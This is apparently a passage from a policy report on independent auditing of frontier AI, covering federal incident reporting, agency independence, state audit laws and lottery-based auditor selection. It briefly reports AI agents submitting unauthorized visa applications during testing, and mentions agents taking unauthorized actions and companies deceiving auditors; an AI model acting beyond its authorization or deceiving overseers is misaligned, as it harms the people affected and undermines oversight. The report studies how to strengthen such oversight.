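The Trump administration is also considering compulsory reporting. On October 4, 2026, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, leads the group, which has 120 days to deliver recommendations. MeriTalk (2026) counts from the announcement, which makes the report due on February 1, 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which would make it due on February 12.

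The charter asks whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. Clayton seems to favor such a requirement. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in October, and argued that a developer is responsible when its product hacks a website. He cited Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August.

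The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warn companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Emil Michael, a Defense Department official and one of the group's vice chairs, is building the reporting system. In November he described progress on national standards for incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

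A reporting duty would help. CNA notes that companies often disclosed this year's incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. But the government would hear nothing about an agent's unauthorized actions if the company's monitoring missed them, or if the rules defined an incident so loosely that the company didn't recognize them as one. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could check whether its reports were complete.

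#### Which model does he have in mind?

In September, Clayton said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation and as the SEC promotes investment while protecting investors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He has also cited the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a guide.

The inspectors differ across these examples. The SEC's system relies on private auditors, aviation relies largely on the manufacturer's own employees, and the Federal Reserve sends its own examiners into banks. Clayton hasn't said which arrangement he would choose for AI, and his remarks may have been only about balancing growth with safety. He has also said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can address harms from AI, which suggests he may not want a new inspectorate. Those laws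 mostly apply after someone has been harmed, so they are a poor substitute for testing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

The companies may settle part of the question before he reports. On December 3 the White House said that the companies in its voluntary accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By February, several companies will probably have auditors they chose themselves, and they may argue that the system works and the government should leave it alone.

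Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's other lead sponsor, objects that the group lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. A president can dissolve a task force, and the next president can ignore its report.

### Can a federal auditor be independent of the president?

Congress's standard way of protecting an agency from political pressure was to put several commissioners in charge and let the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that this limit on removal was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and overruled the 1935 case that had allowed it.

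The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so any official who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive power, but it did not define the term's outer limits.

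A strong AI regulator would do many of the same things. If a commission licensed auditors, ordered tests and fined companies that refused, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members for reaching an unwelcome finding. *Free Enterprise Fund* had already limited protection from dismissal for members of a board beneath another agency, and *Slaughter* now weakens it for members of the agency above too. The current proposals don't attempt such protection, and the NSA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department already answer to the president.

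On the same day, the Court ruled in favor of a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition." An AI regulator created in 2027 would have no such tradition. The ruling also may not apply broadly. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow decision about the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

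The Court also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, such as those an agency head appoints. An AI law that relied on protecting a chief evaluator of that rank would probably end up in court.

#### Protecting the findings

Congress can still regulate how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. On a five-member board, a rule requiring four votes could stop the president's three appointees from punishing a company on their own.

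Such rules protect companies from a hostile board, but they do less to protect the public if the board is inactive. A president who wanted no oversight could dismiss three members and leave the posts empty, leaving the board unable to act. Congress could guard against this by, for example, requiring the agency to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days unless four members voted to withhold it. That duty would remain even if the board lost its members, and the law could let outsiders sue to enforce it.

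Congress could also put the evaluator in the legislative branch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An office like the Government Accountability Office could test AI models and publish its findings, though it probably couldn't license auditors, fine companies or block a release, because those are executive powers. It might also need a congressional subpoena, and perhaps a court, to examine an unwilling company's model.

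Any of these changes would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would therefore need up to 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators to limit the president's control over an AI agency against his wishes.

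## State audit laws and proposals for a neutral body to assign auditors

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. Illinois will require audits, California will register the auditors, and New York has an oversight office but no audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. None of the laws takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

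### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a licensed auditor

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement.

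The company selects the auditor and may pay it. The two are independent if neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee doesn't depend on the result. The audit clause doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," but the clause doesn't require a license or any other official approval. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards," a term that is precisely defined in accounting but has very little meaning in frontier AI.

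This is mainly a compliance audit. The company publishes a safety framework, and the auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Suppose the company promised to run a hacking test before release but ran it two days after. One auditor might leave out the delay as immaterial, while another might report it because the public was using an untested model. A company that chooses its own auditor can look for one that would leave out such deviations.

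The yearly audit could require the auditor to judge questions of substance, because it covers compliance with the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claims that its model gives attackers no meaningful help, the auditor can hardly check the claim without some idea of what the model can do. But the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the auditor might only check that the company had grounds for the claim.

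Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the audit doesn't directly cover this duty because it is in a different section from the one the auditor checks. An auditor might notice an unreported incident while reviewing the company's framework, but wouldn't have to search for one.

#### A report the state may see only in part

The auditor gives its report to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company's redactions still apply.

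The company has to describe and justify its redactions. But the audit section doesn't assign any official to review them, and it's hard to judge a redaction without seeing the removed text. If the auditor found that monitoring had been off for a weekend, the company might remove the dates and the name of the system on security grounds. State officials would then know little more than someone reading the company's website.

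The act does exempt "any unredacted version" of the report in officials' possession from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected the state to obtain full reports in some cases, perhaps during a lawsuit. A clearer rule would give the attorney general the full report from the start and keep the exemption.

#### Using a federal audit instead

A company can satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal law if the state agency decides that the federal law is at least equivalent on incident reporting and outside audits. This would spare companies a second audit. The agency can also designate federal guidance for the same purpose. A company that chose to follow designated guidance and then failed to follow it would be violating Illinois law, even if the guidance was voluntary at the federal level.

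### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. They cover much of what Illinois left out, such as how to qualify auditors and discipline bad ones, but they don't require AI companies to get audited.

SB 813 creates a voluntary form of independent verification organization (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The market-rate limit might prevent disguised bribes, although frontier AI audits hardly have a market rate yet. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control, though it may still hope that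 the company will hire it again.

Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require IVOs to send either body their findings about particular companies.

A company might volunteer for an audit because, in a lawsuit over harm from its AI system, an audit to a recognized standard will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Customers may also prefer an assessed product. Both incentives are stronger for a company selling a customer service agent than for one deciding whether to test a secret model. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the IVO idea, made a similar distinction in the Washington Examiner, where she supported voluntary state markets for everyday risks but considered catastrophic risks too consequential for participation to be optional.

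The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's January version, describes a new AI Standards and Safety Commission and lists Fathom, the nonprofit behind the IVO model, as the bill's source. The final law gives the commission's work to an existing agency instead.

#### The auditor registry

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and their own licensing board would investigate complaints about them.

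An auditor can't take an audit if a financial, business or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of these rules would have barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version replaced these fixed periods with a general rule about conflicts of interest. This makes it easier to staff audits in a small field, but an auditor could start talking to the company about a job the day after signing the report.

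The auditor gives the report to the company. As with SB 813, the state supervises the auditor without automatically receiving its findings.

Supporters compared the registry with financial auditing. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed the two bills as complementary. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. The Chamber had a point, since an auditor can register by filling in forms, without showing that it can find a dangerous flaw. But a registry also collects complaints in one place, and the criteria under SB 813 are due a year before registration begins.

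The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, so companies may have to choose auditors before California has designated any. Illinois could easily improve its law later by accepting only auditors that California or a similar body had approved, unless Congress blocks state audit rules first.

New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. That office would be a natural place to send audit reports, but the state doesn't require companies to produce any.

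### Removing the company's choice

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay auditors. They also want an oversight board to set standards, discipline auditors and decide whether auditors may sell companies other services.

Part of the evidence comes from a comparison of American audit systems, ten of which use third parties. In six of those ten, including the systems for organic food and children's products, the company selects and pays a private auditor. All six require the auditor to be accredited. Illinois therefore departs from normal practice by letting companies choose their auditors freely without requiring accreditation.

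In the other four systems, including nursing home inspections, the regulator selects the auditors, who are public employees. Many reformers want a regulator to assign private auditors for AI, but none of the ten systems works this way. The best evidence for this arrangement is still the Gujarat trial.

Raji and colleagues add evidence from car inspections. When car owners could choose their inspectors, they favored lenient ones. Emissions testing stations with more chances to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. An emissions test has a fairly clear right answer, so the pressure to be lenient could be greater in an adequacy assessment.

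A neutral appointer can still miss an important question. Raji and colleagues describe how the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. The institute began measuring this after outside researchers, whom nobody had appointed, published their own audit. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

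To find such blind spots, Raji and colleagues propose a national system where anyone could report harm from an algorithm, so auditors could focus on repeated complaints. They warn that some communities complain less than others about the same problem. Complaints would also be a poor guide to problems with a model that only a company's staff use, unless those staff could complain safely.

### An independent audit can still be shallow

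Choosing the auditor by lottery wouldn't help much if the auditor then had only three weeks and limited access. Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels by how much time and access the auditor has. In January 2026, they published estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it should catch | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
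| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents and interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities | Already |
| 2 | Months | Internal records, samples of training logs, staff from several departments | Careless practice, selectively reported tests | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, major secret training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
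| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections of buildings | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. OpenAI's current assessors have some of the records required for level 2, but they can't read the company's Slack messages, which level 3 would presumably include.

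Brundage and colleagues want stronger independence rules at higher levels. From level 2, auditors would need waiting periods between jobs, a more diverse set of clients and published terms of engagement. Level 4 calls for several independently selected teams. They also recommend standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor. These would stop a company from demanding a veto over publication, for example, but the company could still pick whichever auditor it expected to be most lenient.

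They suggest that an auditor refused access without good reason should assume the worst, as financial auditors can. In the example of the monitoring system that someone switched off for a weekend, if the company wouldn't show the logs, the auditor could report that the company hadn't shown that monitoring was running, so the company would gain nothing by withholding them.

Many contributors to the paper work for organizations that test AI systems, and two work for an AI insurance company, so their employers could gain from compulsory audits. The contributors' experience makes them good judges of what is feasible, but a regulator should seek a second opinion on how much auditing to require.

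### A levy and a lottery, worked through

Brundage and colleagues list an industry levy among their payment models. The following example uses invented figures to show how a levy might work with a lottery and back-checks.

A neutral board overseeing six companies with combined AI revenue of $200 billion a year would need $40 million: $30 million for six audits, $6 million for back-checks and $4 million for its own staff. It would charge each company 0.02% of its AI revenue. The largest, with $80 billion, would pay $16 million, and the smallest, with $2 billion, would pay $400,000. A laboratory with no revenue would pay a minimum fee based on computing power.

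1. The board publishes a list of qualified auditors. Each declares its shareholdings, recent employers and any other business with the six companies.
2. For each company, the board removes auditors with serious conflicts and draws one of the rest in public. The company can object to an undisclosed conflict, but not to an auditor's reputation for strictness.
3. The board pays a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work. If the auditor discovers something that needs another month, it can apply to the board for more money.
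4. The auditor checks 50 claims, such as whether the company ran its hacking tests on time. It also assesses whether the company's safeguards are adequate.
5. A second team repeats ten of the 50 checks. The first auditor doesn't learn which ones until it has finished.
6. The full report goes to the company's directors and a federal agency on the same day. The public gets a redacted copy, and an arbitrator settles disputes over what to remove.

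If the auditor had falsified one of the 50 claims, the second team would have a 20% chance of checking it. If the auditor had falsified five, the chance of checking at least one would be about 69%. Even a 20% chance could be enough to deter the auditor, because it has little to gain from lying for a company that can't rehire it. The board could add a few more checks wherever employees or outsiders had complained.

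For the adequacy assessment, the second team could instead try to break a safeguard that the first had approved. If the safeguard failed, the board would publish both opinions without punishing either auditor.

A pure lottery gives an excellent auditor no more work than a mediocre one. The board could give auditors with good back-check results two tickets in the next draw. But this would give the board some influence over auditors, so it should use a published formula based on factual checks, where there is a right answer.

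Subcontracting could create a loophole in conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors for subjects such as biological weapons, and recognize that the lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. The board should therefore apply the same rules to both.

### When only four auditors qualify

The lottery depends on having enough auditors. Six companies need six auditors and six second teams, which makes 12 assignments a year. With four qualified firms, each would have to take three.

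If one of the four firms sells software to the next company drawn, and the head of another used to work there, only two firms are eligible. One does the audit and the other repeats part of it, so the lottery only determines which firm does which job. The company then has only two firms to win over with friendly treatment and hints about jobs.

The two firms also know who will check their work, so if they are likely to swap roles at another company, each has a reason to go easy on the other. The board could hardly expel either one, because nobody would be left to do the back-check. With 12 qualified firms and the same two conflicts, ten would remain, each with a one-in-ten chance of being drawn.

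The actual field is closer to the smaller number. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. By that estimate, Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI would be at least 30% of its staff.

The board could reduce the problem by giving all the back-checks to people who don't compete for audits. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and a similar American body could supply the second teams. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the necessary technical skills. A professor could repeat one set of hacking tests without needing to understand the whole company.

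The board could also draw individual auditors by lottery instead of firms. If the four firms employed 60 qualified people, the board could assemble each team from several employers, so that no firm controlled a whole audit. Teams of strangers would work more slowly at first, and each firm would worry about teaching its methods to rivals. Until the pool grows, the board might do better to appoint the lead auditor openly, with written reasons, and use the lottery only to choose the rest of the team and the back-checks. The public would put too much confidence in a choice between two firms if the board called it random.

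### What rotation costs

Changing auditors makes it harder for an assigned auditor and a company to become too friendly, but it also throws away knowledge.

Suppose an auditor needs four months to learn a company's systems, and one month in each later year to catch up with changes.

| Length of assignment | Months spent learning | Months left for auditing | Share left for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
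| 1 year | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 3 years | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| 5 years | 8 | 52 | 87% |

Most of the gain from longer terms comes from extending them from one year to three. At $5 million per audit year, changing auditors annually at all six companies would cost about $5 million a year more in auditors' learning time than changing them every three years. The companies could easily afford this. The lost staff time matters more, because an experienced auditor who is learning where one company keeps its logs isn't examining another company.

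Rotating auditors also exposes a company's secrets to more people. Over six years, six outside teams would gain access to its most sensitive systems if auditors changed yearly, compared with two if they changed every three years. Each new team would also be easiest to mislead in its first few months, when a company might prefer to schedule a questionable launch.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle how often to rotate auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found relatively few benefits from replacing the partner in charge of a financial audit. However, companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after the change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old errors. In food safety, repeated contact with the businesses they inspect can make inspectors more expert but also more vulnerable to social pressure and bribery.

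A single three-year assignment that the board can't renew looks like a reasonable starting point. The company couldn't end it early, and being agreeable wouldn't earn the auditor an extension. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve some knowledge, though the remaining members might also pass on their assumptions. Level 3 audits would need longer assignments because they require several years with the same lead auditor.

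### Who would run the board?

Brundage and colleagues favor a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, with standards that a government would approve. To prevent capture, they would fill much of its board with people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Sharing control among governments would suit an international standards body, but it would be hard to combine with American legal powers such as fining companies, because the Supreme Court wants officials who exercise those powers to answer to the president.

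The signatories of the White House Accord could create a weaker version themselves, without waiting for Congress, by pooling their audit fees and letting an outside body draw the auditors. But a company could leave after a bad report. To discourage this, each might have to deposit several years of fees in advance, which it would lose by leaving. Even then, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept losing $50 million to avoid a damaging audit.

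Insurers could also appoint auditors. Brundage and colleagues see them as natural clients because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This works best for ordinary losses, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's records. They concede that insurance is less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Like an evaluator, an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to pay to prevent a far costlier catastrophe.

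### The main designs compared

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who receives the findings | Who can punish the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Apparently the company | Not stated | The companies | A committee of the company's board | Nobody named |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | The statute and the company's framework | The company; redacted copies go to the state and the public | Nobody named in the audit clause |
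| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | State law; a state agency sets criteria for IVOs | The company | The state agency, by ending a designation or registration; the attorney general on referral |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The company | Presumably the company | The company's framework, within federal minimums | The company; a redacted copy goes to the public | No specific penalty |
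| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | The company, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the company | The statute, applied through the IVO's approved plan | The Under Secretary and the company; a redacted copy goes to the public | The Under Secretary, by revoking the license |
| American AI Security Act | No outside auditor; the NSA reviews the model | The government | The Commerce Department | The NSA, which sends any recommendations to the company | No outside auditor to punish |
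| Levy and lottery | A neutral board, by lot | All the companies, through a levy | The board, with government approval | The company's directors and a federal agency; a redacted copy goes to the public | The board, by removing the auditor from the pool |
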